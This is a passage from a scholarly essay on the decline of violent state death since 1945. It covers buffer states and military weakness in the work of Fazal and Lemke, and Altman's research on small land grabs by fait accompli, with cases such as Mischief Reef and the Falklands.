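More accurate counts of states make the contrast larger. An average of 65 states before 1945 is far too high on the Correlates of War list. By an early count, the list had 23 members in 1816, 34 in 1870 and 61 in 1920. Linear interpolation between these counts gives an average of about 43 states, or roughly 5,500 state-years in total. With 40 deaths, the rate is then about 0.7 per cent a year. The figure of 12,000 state-years after 1945 is more accurate. The list grew from about 66 states in 1946 to 124 in 1965 and 195 in 2011, which gives about 11,900 state-years by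 the end of 2024.

The best starting point for violent state deaths is the count of 35 in Fazal's 2004 article. If two of these came after 1945 (South Vietnam and Kuwait), the other 33 came before.

| | Deaths, 1816–1945 | Annual rate | Expected since 1945 at that rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths, Correlates of War list | 40 | 0.73% | 87 | 8 |
| Violent deaths, Fazal's coding | about 33 | 0.60% | 72 | 4 |

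State deaths of all kinds have therefore fallen to about a tenth of the earlier rate, and violent ones to about an eighteenth. Using the broader total of eleven for all deaths would make little difference.

In 2004, Fazal reached a similar result with a more careful method, a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies a state's risk of death while holding the others constant. After allowing for location, military power and alliances, the hazard ratio for violent state death after 1945 was about 0.06, meaning that a state faced about 6 per cent of the earlier risk. This matches the rough calculation partly by luck, because Fazal's list of deaths stopped in 1992, so it omitted Afghanistan and Iraq.

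Over a century these rates mean very different things for a government. A state that faced a violent-death rate of 0.6 per cent every year for a hundred years would have about a 45 per cent chance of dying violently in that time. At the rate since 1945, which is about 0.03 per cent, the chance would be around 3 per cent. (About half of the states that died violently later came back, so neither figure is the chance of disappearing for good.)

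The end of the empires created more than a hundred new states after 1945, many of them small, poor and barely armed. A shortage of easy targets after the colonial conquests therefore can't explain much of the decline in conquest. If that shortage had been the main limit, conquest should have picked up again in the 1960s.

### How certain is the fall?

Four violent deaths is a small number, and chance could easily have made it two or seven. The standard way to allow for this is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur when each happens independently and at a constant average rate. If the expected number is *m*, the probability of seeing exactly *k* events is

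*P(k) = e⁻ᵐ mᵏ ÷ k!*

The four violent state deaths observed since 1945 give a 95 per cent interval of 1.1 to 10.2 for the expected number, while the pre-1945 rate predicts 72. The pre-1945 count is also uncertain, but even the lower end of its interval, about 23 deaths, would predict 50 since 1945. Counting all twelve of the critic's violent deaths raises the upper end of the post-1945 interval only to 21. For deaths of every kind, the eight observed give an interval of 3.5 to 15.8, compared with a prediction of 87.

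Chance is very unlikely to explain these numbers. But the calculation assumes that state deaths are independent, and they were not. Germany eliminated several states within weeks in 1940, and if Hitler had lost in France that spring, a few of the later deaths would probably not have happened.

One crude remedy is to exclude the Second World War. Without the 18 deaths of 1936–45, the earlier rate on the Correlates of War list falls to about 0.45 per cent, and at that rate we would still expect more than 50 deaths since 1945. Fazal's 2004 article made a similar check, and excluding the war's deaths left its main results unchanged.

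A stricter remedy is to count episodes instead of states. Leaving out Austria-Hungary's, the 39 deaths before 1945 came from about 13 episodes: the unification of Italy, Prussia's wars of 1866 and 1870–71, the war against Paraguay, the seven takeovers of single countries from Tunisia to the Dominican Republic, Italy's conquest of Ethiopia, and the Second World War and the events leading up to it. That is about one episode per decade. At that rate, we would expect eight in the eight decades since 1945, but on Fazal's coding there were four. With an expected count of eight, four or fewer would occur about 10 per cent of the time, so the decline is not statistically significant by this test.

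This test is probably too strict. It ignores the growth in the number of states, and a world with three times as many potential victims and aggressors should have more episodes. Scaling by state-years raises the expected number from 8 to 28, which makes a count of four extremely unlikely. The test also leaves out the dozens of colonial campaigns that ended the African and Asian states in Butcher and Griffiths's data. Including them would greatly raise the expected number.

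Before 1945 a single great war could eliminate many states at once, but no episode since then has eliminated more than one. Whether that change will last depends largely on whether great wars have become less likely, which researchers who study war disagree about.

In *Only the Dead*, Braumoeller (2019) concluded that the evidence does not support the thesis, associated with Steven Pinker, that war is in long-term decline. A few very large wars account for most of the deaths, and they are rare. Several decades without one are quite likely even if the underlying danger has not changed, so such a gap is weak evidence of a permanent decline.

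On the Correlates of War list, no state died in the 44 years from 1816 to 1859, and then 14 died in the next 12 years. An observer in 1859 who relied on that list could have argued that states of any importance no longer died. At the average rate for 1816–1945, we would expect about ten deaths in those 44 years, and the Poisson calculation puts the chance of none at less than one in 10,000, so the rate clearly wasn't constant. The early calm was partly an illusion, because the list leaves out Punjab and most of the other states that died in those years. But the calm was real for the European states on the list, and it ended abruptly.

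According to a review in Law & Liberty, Braumoeller accepts that parts of the world occasionally become less prone to war. He attributes these "islands of peace" to international orders, meaning security arrangements among states that include at least one major power. His examples are the Concert of Europe after 1815 and the Western order after 1945. But he argues that rival orders can also clash violently, as the Western and communist orders did during the Cold War.

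There is also evidence for the opposing view. In *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle*, Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett (2006) used revised figures for 1900 to 2002 and found that the risk of dying in battle fell significantly after the Second World War and again after the Cold War. They were responding to an earlier article that used Correlates of War data for 1816 to 1997 to argue that the risk had stayed roughly constant, and they found irregularities in its figures for deaths.

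The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Each person's risk of dying in battle can fall while wars break out as often as before, for instance if the wars are smaller or the world's population grows faster than the number of battle deaths. A series that begins in 1900 also has both world wars in its first half, so almost any later period will look peaceful by comparison. Lacina and colleagues make a good case that the risk did fall, but two world wars in a century of data give little basis for predicting when another might occur.

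A war need not eliminate a state. Iran and Iraq fought from 1980 to 1988, and hundreds of thousands of people died, but both states survived with their borders essentially unchanged. Braumoeller could therefore be right about the frequency of war without casting doubt on the fall in state death since 1945. His caution does apply to forecasts. If the rate since 1945 continued, a world of 195 states would see a violent state death about once every 15 years, with a Poisson interval of 6 to 56 years for the average gap. That interval reflects only the uncertainty from counting four events. It doesn't account for the possibility of another war like the Second World War, which eliminated more than a dozen states.

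## Were militarily weak states more likely to die?

Elimination can spread better military methods only if states with worse ones die more often. Fazal tested a version of this idea in 2004 and found that the link between a state's power and its survival was "tenuous", and that a state's location mattered more.

### How event history analysis works

Comparing how long weak and strong states lasted is difficult because most of the states on the usual lists still exist. Nobody knows how long they will last, and leaving them out would mean studying only the states that died. Medical researchers have the same problem when a drug trial ends with most of the patients still living. They handle it with survival analysis, which political scientists call event history analysis.

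The method compares each state that died with all the states that still existed at that point and could have died instead. If states lying between two rivals made up 20 per cent of the states at risk but 40 per cent of the deaths (invented figures), such a state would face about 2.7 times the risk of any other state. States that never die still contribute information, because they are in the comparison group each time another state dies.

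Fazal's Cox model is a form of this method:

*h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)*

Here *h(t)* is a state's hazard rate at time *t*, *h₀(t)* is the rate for a baseline state, and the *x*'s are traits such as military power, which can change from year to year. The researcher estimates the *b*'s from the data. The hazard ratio for a one-unit increase in a trait is exp(*b*), and a ratio of 1 means the trait makes no difference to the hazard rate.

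### Fazal's results

According to study notes on Fazal's article, the main test covered the 35 violent state deaths on the Correlates of War list, and Fazal treated a state that died and later came back as a new case so that hindsight would not affect the coding.

Fazal measured military power with the Composite Index of National Capability, also from the Correlates of War Project. It averages a state's shares of the world's military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, energy use, total population and urban population. Fazal also included a variable for whether the state had an ally in a given year.

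Fazal was most interested in whether a state was a buffer, meaning that it lay between two rivals. The rivals came from Gary Goertz and Paul Diehl's dataset of pairs of states with a long run of military disputes. For each pair, Fazal drew lines between the two countries' outer borders and counted any state inside that zone as a buffer, unless an ocean separated the rivals. Poland, Belgium, Korea and Jordan were all buffers at some time.

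Buffer states had a hazard ratio of about 2.4 for violent death and about 3.1 for death of any kind. Neither power nor alliances had a statistically significant effect. Among buffer states alone, Fazal found that more powerful ones had a slightly lower risk of death overall but no lower risk of violent death.

If an ordinary state had a 0.5 per cent chance of dying violently each year, roughly the rate before 1945, it would have a 39 per cent chance of doing so within a century. A buffer state, with 2.4 times the yearly risk, would have a 70 per cent chance.

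The main results stayed much the same under several changes to the coding. Because of the ocean rule, the countries of Cold War Europe did not count as buffers between the United States and the Soviet Union. Counting them as buffers made little difference, nor did adding the Soviet satellites to the list of state deaths.

The result for power is less informative than it looks, because 35 deaths are not many. Suppose we divide the states into a weak half and a strong half. The standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is then roughly

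*1 ÷ √(D × p × (1 − p))*,

where *D* is the number of deaths and *p* is the share of states in one group. With 35 deaths and equal halves, this comes to 0.34. Even if the estimated hazard ratio were exactly 1, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.9. Fazal used a continuous measure of power, so the real calculation differs, but a study of this size could easily miss a risk that was half as high again for weak states. It could hardly miss a tenfold one.

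The buffer result is awkward for Waltz's selection argument, since a government can copy a rival's general staff but can't move its country.

### Why two rivals endanger the state between them

Fazal argues that a buffer state is at risk even though the rivals on either side both benefit from its independence. The buffer separates their armies, and neither wants the other to have its land. But each fears that the other will conquer it first and gain both strength and a better position for the next war. Either could promise to leave the buffer alone, but no authority exists to enforce the promise, and if one rival broke it, the other might respond too late.

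Fear of a rival can outweigh the shared interest in keeping a buffer state independent, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an independent buffer is worth 10 to each rival, seizing it first is worth 6 after subtracting the losses from fighting, and losing it to the other rival is worth 0. If a government thinks its rival will seize the buffer with probability *p*, waiting is worth 10 × (1 − *p*), so seizing it first is better once *p* exceeds 0.4. Each side knows the other can make the same calculation, which gives both a further reason to expect an attack.

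In this calculation, the buffer's own army matters only because it makes the country harder to seize. If a stronger army reduced the value of seizing the buffer from 6 to 3, a rival would attack only when *p* exceeded 0.7. The army would then deter a rival that merely feared the other was about to move, but not one that was nearly certain of it. A strong buffer is also a greater danger to either rival if it sides with the other.

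Fazal's main illustration is Poland, which lay between Russia, Prussia and Austria. Maria Theresa of Austria disliked the first partition in 1772 but joined it because refusing would have left the land to the other two. To make up for Poland's weakness, its parliament voted in 1788 to expand the army to 100,000 men and in 1791 adopted a constitution that strengthened the central government. Russia invaded the following year. Prussia, which had signed an alliance with Poland in 1790, took a share in the second partition, and the third eliminated the country in 1795. Poland had fallen behind its neighbours, but they destroyed it while it was catching up, and the reforms may have hastened its end.

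The partitions happened before 1816, so the statistical evidence does not include them. It does include Korea, which fits the mechanism well. Japan fought China in 1894–95 and Russia in 1904–05, both times largely over influence in Korea, and annexed the country in 1910.

Fazal also discusses the American occupation of the Dominican Republic in 1916, a state death that is not coded as a buffer case. Washington worried that Germany would gain a foothold in the Caribbean, so fear of a rival played a part even though the Dominican Republic did not lie between the two powers. This makes the theory more plausible as an account of governments' thinking. But if rivalry can explain deaths inside and outside buffer zones, it is harder to say what evidence would count against the theory.

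In *State Death*, Fazal allows that buffer states can survive in rare cases, when something limits their neighbours' resources or incentives to attack. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to keep their troops out of its central river basin, and both kept the agreement. Evidently, rivals can sometimes make credible promises, perhaps when neither wants the land enough to fight the other for it.

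### Territorial disputes and missing embassies

Valeriano and Van Benthuysen extended Fazal's study by adding territorial disputes, arguing that quarrels over land raise the stakes of a conflict and lead to war more often than any other issue. They found that involvement in such a dispute reliably predicts state death.

It is less clear what the link between territorial disputes and state death explains. A government that intends to annex its neighbour will usually claim some of the neighbour's land first, as Iraq did with Kuwait in 1990, so the dispute may be an early stage of the conquest. Territorial disputes might also explain why buffer states were more likely to die, if these disputes both make the states on either side rivals and lead to the buffer state's elimination.

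Lemke tested that possibility in "Political Geography and the Survival of States", a chapter of *How States Die* (2025). He found strong support for the idea that buffer states are more likely to die, and none for the explanation based on territorial disagreements. This is good evidence for Fazal's theory, since Lemke used a different definition of the state and a largely different set of state deaths. He also found that buffer states are more likely to lose wars, which contributes to their higher risk of death. Military strength may therefore matter more than Fazal's model suggests.

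Colonial conquest is a bigger problem for the claim that power hardly matters. The 2004 study relied on the Correlates of War list, so it left out most states without resident embassies. These states had the largest disadvantage in weapons, and Fazal's example of Punjab suggests that they were also more exposed to colonial conquest. An embassy was a sign that a European government regarded the country as an equal.

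At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state in Sudan and lost about 50 of its own. The Mahdist state collapsed soon afterwards. Ethiopia, which had bought large numbers of modern rifles, defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896 and remained independent for another forty years.

These two cases suggest that falling behind militarily left states highly vulnerable to European armies. But they are only two cases, and Ethiopia also had mountains and a large population. A fair test would need to cover the weapons of many African and Asian states, including those that survived.

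### Lemke's broader test

Lemke's 2025 book covers many more deaths than Fazal's article. Its data on territorial contenders go back to 1810, and the contenders vary widely in strength. In an earlier version of the data, Lemke and Crabtree found that some had nearly 300,000 troops, more than thirty times the average. If strength protected states, a sample this varied should have a good chance of showing it.

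Lemke found that a state's strength is unrelated to whether it dies, and that winning conflicts is not associated with longer survival. The second finding contradicts the common view that states good at war benefit from it. But Gleditsch's review of the book notes that the findings support the argument that defeat increases a state's risk of death.

The two findings are compatible if winners and losers are both compared with states that did not fight. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of dying each year is 1 per cent for a state at peace, 1 per cent for a recent winner and 3 per cent for a recent loser. Winning then makes a state no safer than staying out of the war, but losing triples its risk, so its government has good reason to avoid defeat.

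Defeat in war is linked to state death but military weakness is not, which is more puzzling because weak states presumably lose more of the wars they fight. They may fight fewer wars, or fight mainly against other weak opponents. Measured strength also may not predict well who wins. Many territorial contenders receive military support from a recognised state, so a contender's own troops may be a poor measure of the forces that defend it.

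Lemke's sample covers only the developing world, which can change the results. In another chapter, *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), Lemke attributes one difference from earlier research to the exclusion of developed countries. Because the sample omits Hanover, Poland and the Baltic states, it provides little evidence about rivalry between industrial powers.

The second limit is that Lemke counts every form of state death. Somalia had one of the largest armies in Africa in the late 1970s, but that army could not prevent the state's collapse in 1991, and parts of it fought on both sides. Military strength may protect a state from its neighbours but not from its own citizens. If so, a study that counts both conquests and collapses will find a weaker effect of strength than one that counts only conquests.

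### Does this mean that lag goes unpunished?

The usual indices of power mostly measure size, so studies that rely on them don't show that states can safely fall behind. When China and Japan went to war in 1894, China had about ten times as many people and ranked higher on the Composite Index of National Capability. Japan had the more modern forces and won within a year. A study that used the index would count China as the stronger state and its defeat as evidence that strength doesn't help.

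The index also compares each state's strength with the whole world's, but a state's safety usually depends on its strength relative to its neighbors. Poland was far stronger than Uruguay in 1939, but it was more vulnerable because it bordered Germany and the Soviet Union.

Weak states may also survive because they behave cautiously. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a weak state has a 1 per cent chance of going to war in any year and a 30 per cent chance of dying if it does, while a strong state has a 3 per cent chance of war and a 10 per cent chance of dying. Both have a 0.3 per cent chance of dying each year. An event history analysis would find no effect of strength, although a weak state is three times as likely to die in any given war.

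Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, gives a reason to think that strong states do take more risks. He argues that competition between great powers favours states that expand their influence, even when expansion makes them less safe. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all dropped out of that competition and survived, while stronger states collapsed. In his view, it is much harder to remain a great power than to survive, so states that fall behind usually lose their great-power status.

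That penalty may be enough to make other states imitate the leaders. Rendall points out that Germany copied the nationalism that had helped Napoleonic France conquer half of Europe, although France lost in the end. But the governments of Spain and Portugal tolerated a lower rank, and it is not obvious that a government today would risk its security to avoid losing rank.

Cautious states could still lose territory or independence. Siam surrendered what is now Laos to France in 1893 and four Malay states to Britain in 1909, losses that a count of state deaths leaves out. Other rulers gave up their foreign policy without a fight and accepted a stronger state's protection. These cases are state deaths under Fazal's definition, but a study limited to violent deaths would exclude them. Some weak states instead found an ally to protect them. Defeat can also do lasting damage to a state that survives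 it. Schenoni's *Bringing War Back In* argues that defeated states are difficult to rebuild and recover only when they face new external threats.

Adaptation is harder to allow for. Governments that feel threatened tend to modernise, while those that feel safe can put it off, so the states that lag often have little to fear. In the following invented example, 20 of 100 states face a dangerous neighbour, and lagging triples the risk of death for those 20 but doesn't change it for the rest.

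| | Modern states | Annual risk | Lagging states | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened | 18 | 1% | 2 | 3% |
| Safe | 10 | 0.2% | 70 | 0.2% |
| All | 28 | 0.71% | 72 | 0.28% |

A researcher who compared all modern states with all lagging ones would find that the modern states died more than twice as often. Lagging would look like an advantage, even though it was extremely dangerous for states with enemies. Controlling for threat would solve this problem in principle. Fazal's buffer variable partly does this, but it misses states with a single dangerous neighbour. Also, when nearly all threatened states modernise, few threatened laggards remain for comparison.

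This argument can be misused to claim that the pressure is strong whether or not any states die. It is persuasive only with independent evidence that governments modernised out of fear and that the reforms protected them. Japan's modernisation after American warships arrived in 1853 is a good example of the fear, but it is much harder to know whether Japan would otherwise have lost its independence.

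### What evidence would settle it

Researchers would need to measure lag directly, for example by counting the years each state trailed its most dangerous neighbour in adopting breech-loading rifles, a general staff or military aircraft. They would also need a record of what states gave up without dying, including demands they accepted before any fighting. The three main explanations for the weak link between power and survival would then lead to different predictions.

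| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Lag does little harm | Threatened states that lag lose no more land or independence than threatened states that keep up |
| Weak states avoid fights | Lagging states rarely die but make many concessions |
| States modernise in time | Reforms follow soon after a neighbour's defeat, and threatened states that can't reform suffer heavy losses |

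The last prediction is the hardest to test, because the test requires states that failed to modernise for reasons unrelated to the danger they faced. States under arms embargoes often don't qualify, because governments often impose embargoes when they see a war coming. In 1935 Britain and France stopped selling weapons to both Italy and Ethiopia as the two moved towards war. Unlike Ethiopia, Italy made its own weapons, and its troops were in Addis Ababa by May 1936.

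## Has conquest stopped, or have the conquests become smaller?

A list of state deaths leaves out countries that lost territory but survived. Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, has collected such cases and found that attempts to seize part of a state remained common after 1945, although attempts to seize a whole state became rare. The places states now try to seize are usually small, and many have almost no inhabitants.

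### Counting attempts at conquest

Altman's figures come from three works. *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017) compared two ways of gaining land, seizing it and threatening the owner into giving it up. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) examined how attempts at conquest had changed. The book *Taking Territory* (2026) draws on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

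These attempts include failures, like Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982, and successes, like Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. An attempt counts as conquest only if the attacker wants to keep the land, so the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is excluded, although Fazal counts it as a violent state death.

Earlier studies concluded that conquest fell sharply after 1945 and virtually ended after 1975, but small seizures are easy to miss. The Correlates of War Project counts a conflict between states as a war only if about 1,000 soldiers die in battle, and a state can seize an empty island without killing anyone.

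Lists of territorial disputes are a better place to look for such cases. The Issue Correlates of War (ICOW) Project's *The ICOW Territorial Claims Data Set* covers disputes in which official representatives of at least two states explicitly claimed the same place. It contains 372 such places between 1816 and 2001, or 837 claims if each pair of rival claimants is counted separately. Of those claims, 109 were still open at the end of that period, nearly half of them in Asia and Oceania. The dataset also records whether anyone lives permanently in the disputed place, an indicator that Altman adapted.

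Most of these disputes are peaceful most of the time. In the regions where the ICOW Project has finished collecting data on negotiations, it found 205 militarised disputes and 1,004 attempts at peaceful settlement over a combined 6,052 years of claims. That is about one militarised dispute per 30 years of a claim, and many of these involve only threats or shows of force.

The 2017 article counted 75 land grabs since 1945, or about one a year. By comparison, there have been four violent state deaths since 1945 on Fazal's coding. Spread evenly over all the states that existed in those years, 75 land grabs give each state a risk of about 0.7 per cent a year. By coincidence, this is almost exactly the rate at which states on the Correlates of War list died between 1816 and 1945. An average state since the Second World War has thus been about as likely to have some land seized in a given year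 as an average state before it was to disappear. (The 75 grabs and the book's 175 attempts measure somewhat different things, so subtracting one from the other does not give the number before 1945.)

Altman found that conquest overall became less frequent after 1945, but that seizures of small, sparsely populated areas with no garrison did not. However, if the number of small seizures per year stayed level while the number of states tripled, the risk to each state fell considerably. Researchers can also probably find a minor border incident from 1995 more easily than one from 1925, which would hide part of any real decline. Neither point casts much doubt on the finding that small seizures have continued.

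### How a fait accompli works

Before 1945, states that wanted land often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Today they more often seize a small area and then try to avoid a war, a method Altman calls the fait accompli.

The attacker first chooses a place that the victim is unlikely to fight for. A low population helps, because few citizens then come under foreign rule. It also helps if the victim has no garrison there, since the attacker can move in without killing anyone. The attacker then takes the place before the victim can send troops, and digs in. The victim must then either accept the loss or start a fight to reverse it.

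China's seizure of Mischief Reef in the South China Sea followed this pattern closely. The reef lies about 250 kilometres from the Philippine island of Palawan and is under water at high tide. Nobody lived there and no Philippine troops guarded it. In early 1995 the Philippines discovered that China had built huts on stilts there, which China described as shelters for fishermen. The United States had closed its last large base in the Philippines in 1992, and the Philippine navy had little chance of removing the Chinese by itself. The Philippines protested and destroyed Chinese markers on other nearby reefs but did not attack the huts. China later built an artificial island with a runway on the reef.

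Argentina tried something similar in the Falklands and failed. About 1,800 people lived on the islands, along with a garrison of about 70 Royal Marines. The islands lie roughly 500 kilometres from Argentina and nearly 13,000 from Britain. Argentine troops landed on 2 April 1982 and took the capital within hours. They were careful not to kill any British soldiers, and Argentina's ruling junta expected Britain to protest and then negotiate.

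Britain instead sent a fleet. The islanders were British and wanted to remain so, and newspapers had printed photographs of the marines lying face down after their surrender. British troops landed on 21 May, and the Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June, after about 900 people had died. Argentina's president, General Leopoldo Galtieri, lost office within days.

The Falklands were small but inhabited, and the landing forced British soldiers to surrender. Altman argues that seizing inhabited or defended territory is more likely to provoke a violent response. But the outcome also depended on Britain's ability to fight so far from home. In 1981 the British government had announced large cuts to the navy, including the sale of one of the two aircraft carriers it later used in the war. If Argentina had waited a year or two, Britain might have had to accept the loss.

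A simple calculation shows why the risk of war has to be very low for a small seizure to make sense. Let *V* be the value of the place to the attacker, *L* its loss if the victim fights back, and *q* the probability that the victim does. The seizure is worth attempting only if

*(1 − q) × V > q × L*, or equivalently *q < V ÷ (V + L)*.

Suppose a war would leave the attacker 30 units worse off (all these figures are invented). The attacker could then justify up to a 25 per cent chance of war to seize a province worth 10, but only about a 3 per cent chance to seize a reef worth 1. Seizing less land therefore does not by itself make the gamble worthwhile. The attacker also needs a place the victim is much less likely to fight for, which may be why garrisons and inhabitants matter so much.

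Attackers do not always estimate that chance correctly. In *Taking Territory*, Altman argues that miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars since 1945. War on the Rocks reports that Paul Hensel and Hein Goemans found that 85 per cent of fatal militarised conflicts between states since 1945 involved a territorial issue. This suggests that taking risks over land is unusually dangerous, but land grabs did not necessarily start all of those conflicts, because two states can disagree about a border while fighting mainly over something else.

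The victim can also respond by seizing territory itself. In May 2020 Chinese troops advanced and fortified positions along the disputed border with India (Altman 2020). A brawl in June killed at least 20 Indian and four Chinese soldiers, although neither side fired a gun. In *What the History of Modern Conquest Tells Us*, Altman suggested that India might copy China's tactics by advancing elsewhere along the border. Seven weeks later, Indian troops occupied heights near Pangong Lake, avoiding positions Chinese soldiers already held.

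In the interview *Rewind and Reconnoiter*, Altman (2024) called the Chinese advances successful, "at the risk of oversimplifying", because China still held some of the areas it had occupied. Two months later, India and China agreed to resume patrols in two of the disputed areas, which makes the success look less complete. India's own advance may have given it something to bargain with.

Russia's seizure of Crimea is a less typical example of recent conquest than it is often taken to be. Altman (2021), in *The Future of Conquest*, wrote that conquest today "looks like what Russia did in Crimea". The seizure was typical in being quick and nearly bloodless, but unusual in that more than two million people lived in Crimea and Ukraine had thousands of troops there. Russia could avoid a battle partly because it already had a naval base on the peninsula, from which its soldiers could surround Ukrainian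 barracks, and partly because the government in Kyiv was only days old and did not order its troops to fight. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 followed the older pattern, in which the attacker fights a war to take a large area.

### Why threats seldom win land

Altman's 2017 article counts only one coercive threat that has won territory since 1945, compared with the 75 land grabs. A threat had worked for Germany in 1938, when Hitler threatened war over the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia where most of the country's Germans lived, and Britain and France pressed the Czechoslovak government to give it up.

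A threat has several disadvantages compared with a seizure. It warns the victim, who can then send troops to the disputed place. It also requires the victim to hand over land publicly, which is humiliating and may encourage further demands. If the victim refuses, the state that made the threat must either start a war or back down, whereas after a successful seizure the victim has to make that choice.

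The contrast of 75 to one does not show that threats rarely work, because it does not count the threats that failed. Governments may make few threats over land because they expect them to fail. Threats also play some part in most successful seizures. The Philippines left Mischief Reef alone largely because of the unstated threat that China could sink Philippine ships.

Land also sometimes changes hands without a seizure or an open threat. In 2011 Tajikistan ratified an agreement that gave China about 1,000 square kilometres of the Pamir mountains, less than 1 per cent of the country. China had claimed far more, and Tajik officials presented the settlement as a success. Tajikistan may have given up some land because it was weak, but a count of conquests would not include the case.

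### Why states seize land of little value

Most explanations of territorial conflict start with the value of the land. The ICOW Project measures this value on a scale from 0 to 12, with up to six points from each of the two rival states. A state adds one point each if the place has valuable resources, a strategic location or a permanent population, and one each if the state regards the place as part of its homeland, shares an identity with its residents or has ruled it within the past two centuries. If these explanations are right, states should fight hardest over places with high scores.

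Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that neither the material nor the ethnic value of the land explains most of the escalation since 1945. They argue that people more often seize territory "to be seen seizing it". They trace many attempts to military officers who hope that a successful seizure will bring them promotion or political office. Such attempts should be more common in states where the armed forces have more political power.

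They tested this by statistically analyzing attempts at conquest in territorial disputes from 1965 to 2000, using new geographical data on the disputed places, and by tracing how every attempt since 1945 came about. They concluded from both methods that officers' careers play an important part. Altman's book gives similar weight to image and domestic politics.

Argentina in 1982 fits this explanation well. Officers ran the government, the economy was in crisis, and a large crowd had protested against the junta in Buenos Aires three days before the landing. The navy's commander, Admiral Jorge Anaya, had long wanted to take the Falkland Islands, which produced mainly wool, and had supported Galtieri's rise to the presidency.

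Pakistan's seizure of mountain posts near Kargil in 1999 is another plausible example. Indian troops left these posts each winter, and Pakistani soldiers moved in before the Indians returned. The army chief, Pervez Musharraf, planned the operation with a few other generals. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif later said that they had not properly informed him, which Musharraf denied. India retook many of the heights in two months of fighting, and Pakistan withdrew from the rest under American pressure. Despite this failure, Musharraf seized power that October.

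In the earlier calculation, an ambitious officer's *V* and *L* differ from his country's. If success would bring him a promotion worth 5 and his personal loss from a war would be only 10, he should accept up to a 33 per cent chance of war, even for a reef worth very little to the state.

The statistical evidence leaves some doubt about whether military rule causes land grabs. Countries with dangerous neighbours may give their armies more political power and may also have more reason to seize a hilltop. Military rule and land grabs would then go together even if officers' career ambitions played no part. Tracing individual decisions helps, but officers rarely write down that they want a war to advance their careers. A study of disputed territories also leaves out places that nobody claims. The value of land may influence which places states dispute, even if it doesn't predict which disputes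 escalate.

If Altman and Lee are right, the attacker's politics explain the timing of seizures better than the victim's weakness does. Weakness still affects whether an ambitious officer thinks he can succeed.

### How much do the victims lose?

Losses vary enormously in size. The table compares some of the best-known losses since 1945 with three earlier ones, using approximate figures. The later cases include several of the largest since 1945, so a typical victim in that period has lost much less than these cases suggest.

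| Loser | Territory lost | Share of its area | Share of its people |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1871 | Alsace and part of Lorraine | under 3% | 4% |
| Hungary, 1920 | Slovakia, Transylvania and other regions | two thirds | nearly 60% |
| Czechoslovakia, 1938 | Sudetenland | a fifth | a quarter |
| Jordan, 1967 | West Bank | 6% | nearly half |
| Syria, 1967 | Golan Heights | under 1% | 2% |
| Cyprus, 1974 | Northern Cyprus | over a third | about a third |
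| Ukraine, 2014 | Crimea | 4–5% | 5% |
| Philippines, 1995 | Mischief Reef | none above water at high tide | none |

Losses after 1945 could still be severe, as they were for Jordan and Cyprus. Jordan's population fell by almost half when it lost the West Bank, though it had taken the area in the war of 1948 and few governments recognised its rule there. Turkey's invasion of Cyprus drove more than 150,000 Greek Cypriots from their homes. Both countries lost to armies much stronger than their own.

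Four states have died violently since 1945, each losing all of its territory. To equal that loss, the 75 land grabs would have to have taken more than 5 per cent of the victim's territory on average, and most were probably far smaller. Measured by the share of a country's land lost, the destruction of whole states still accounts for most of the danger, even though land grabs are nearly twenty times as frequent.

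The combined danger is also much lower than before 1945. If the average grab takes 1 per cent of a country (an invented figure, and probably too high), states lost about 0.04 per cent of their territory a year to the four deaths and 75 grabs. Before 1945, they lost about 0.6 per cent a year, fifteen times as much, to violent deaths alone, and that figure excludes the provinces that surviving states lost.

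Area is a poor measure of some losses, though. The Golan Heights overlook both northern Israel and the road to Damascus, so they matter to both armies far more than their size suggests. When Germany took the Sudetenland, a fifth of Czechoslovakia, it also took the country's border fortifications. The rest of the country was then almost indefensible, and German troops occupied Prague less than six months later. No small seizure since 1945 has led to the loss of the rest of the country in this way, and most took places that mattered little to the victim's defense.

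### Were the victims the weaker side?

In many of the famous cases, a weaker state attacked a stronger one. Argentina was weaker than Britain, and Pakistan was weaker than India in 1965, when it sent fighters into Kashmir, and in 1999. Somalia invaded the Ogaden region of Ethiopia, a much larger country, in 1977. Eritrea occupied the border town of Badme in 1998, although Ethiopia had well over ten times Eritrea's population. Two years after attacking, none of these states still held what it had seized.

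Stronger attackers were better at keeping what they took. India took Goa from Portugal in 1961, and Portugal, 8,000 kilometres away, could do nothing about it. China took the western Paracel Islands from South Vietnam in 1974. Turkey, Israel and Russia also kept much of what they seized. These examples suggest that strength matters more for keeping land than for deciding to take it. But well-known cases are not a fair sample, because a failed seizure that ends in a war gets much more attention than the quiet seizure of a reef.

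Libya and Chad are an exception. Libya occupied the Aouzou Strip, a desert region of northern Chad, in 1973, and by the mid-1980s it had tanks and aircraft across much of northern Chad. Chad was one of the poorest states in the world, but in 1987 its soldiers, in Toyota pickup trucks and with French anti-tank missiles, destroyed several Libyan bases. France also provided air cover. Libya kept the strip until 1994, when it withdrew after losing a case at the International Court of Justice.

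A fait accompli usually targets a place without soldiers, and a state can station soldiers there without catching up in military technology. India now keeps troops on the Kargil heights through the winter. In 1999 the Philippines deliberately ran an old warship aground on Second Thomas Shoal, near Mischief Reef, and stationed a few marines aboard. Chinese vessels have rammed and blocked the boats that supply them, but for more than two decades China left the ship alone. The marines could not defeat the Chinese navy, but China would have had to attack them to remove them, and the United States has a defence treaty with the Philippines.

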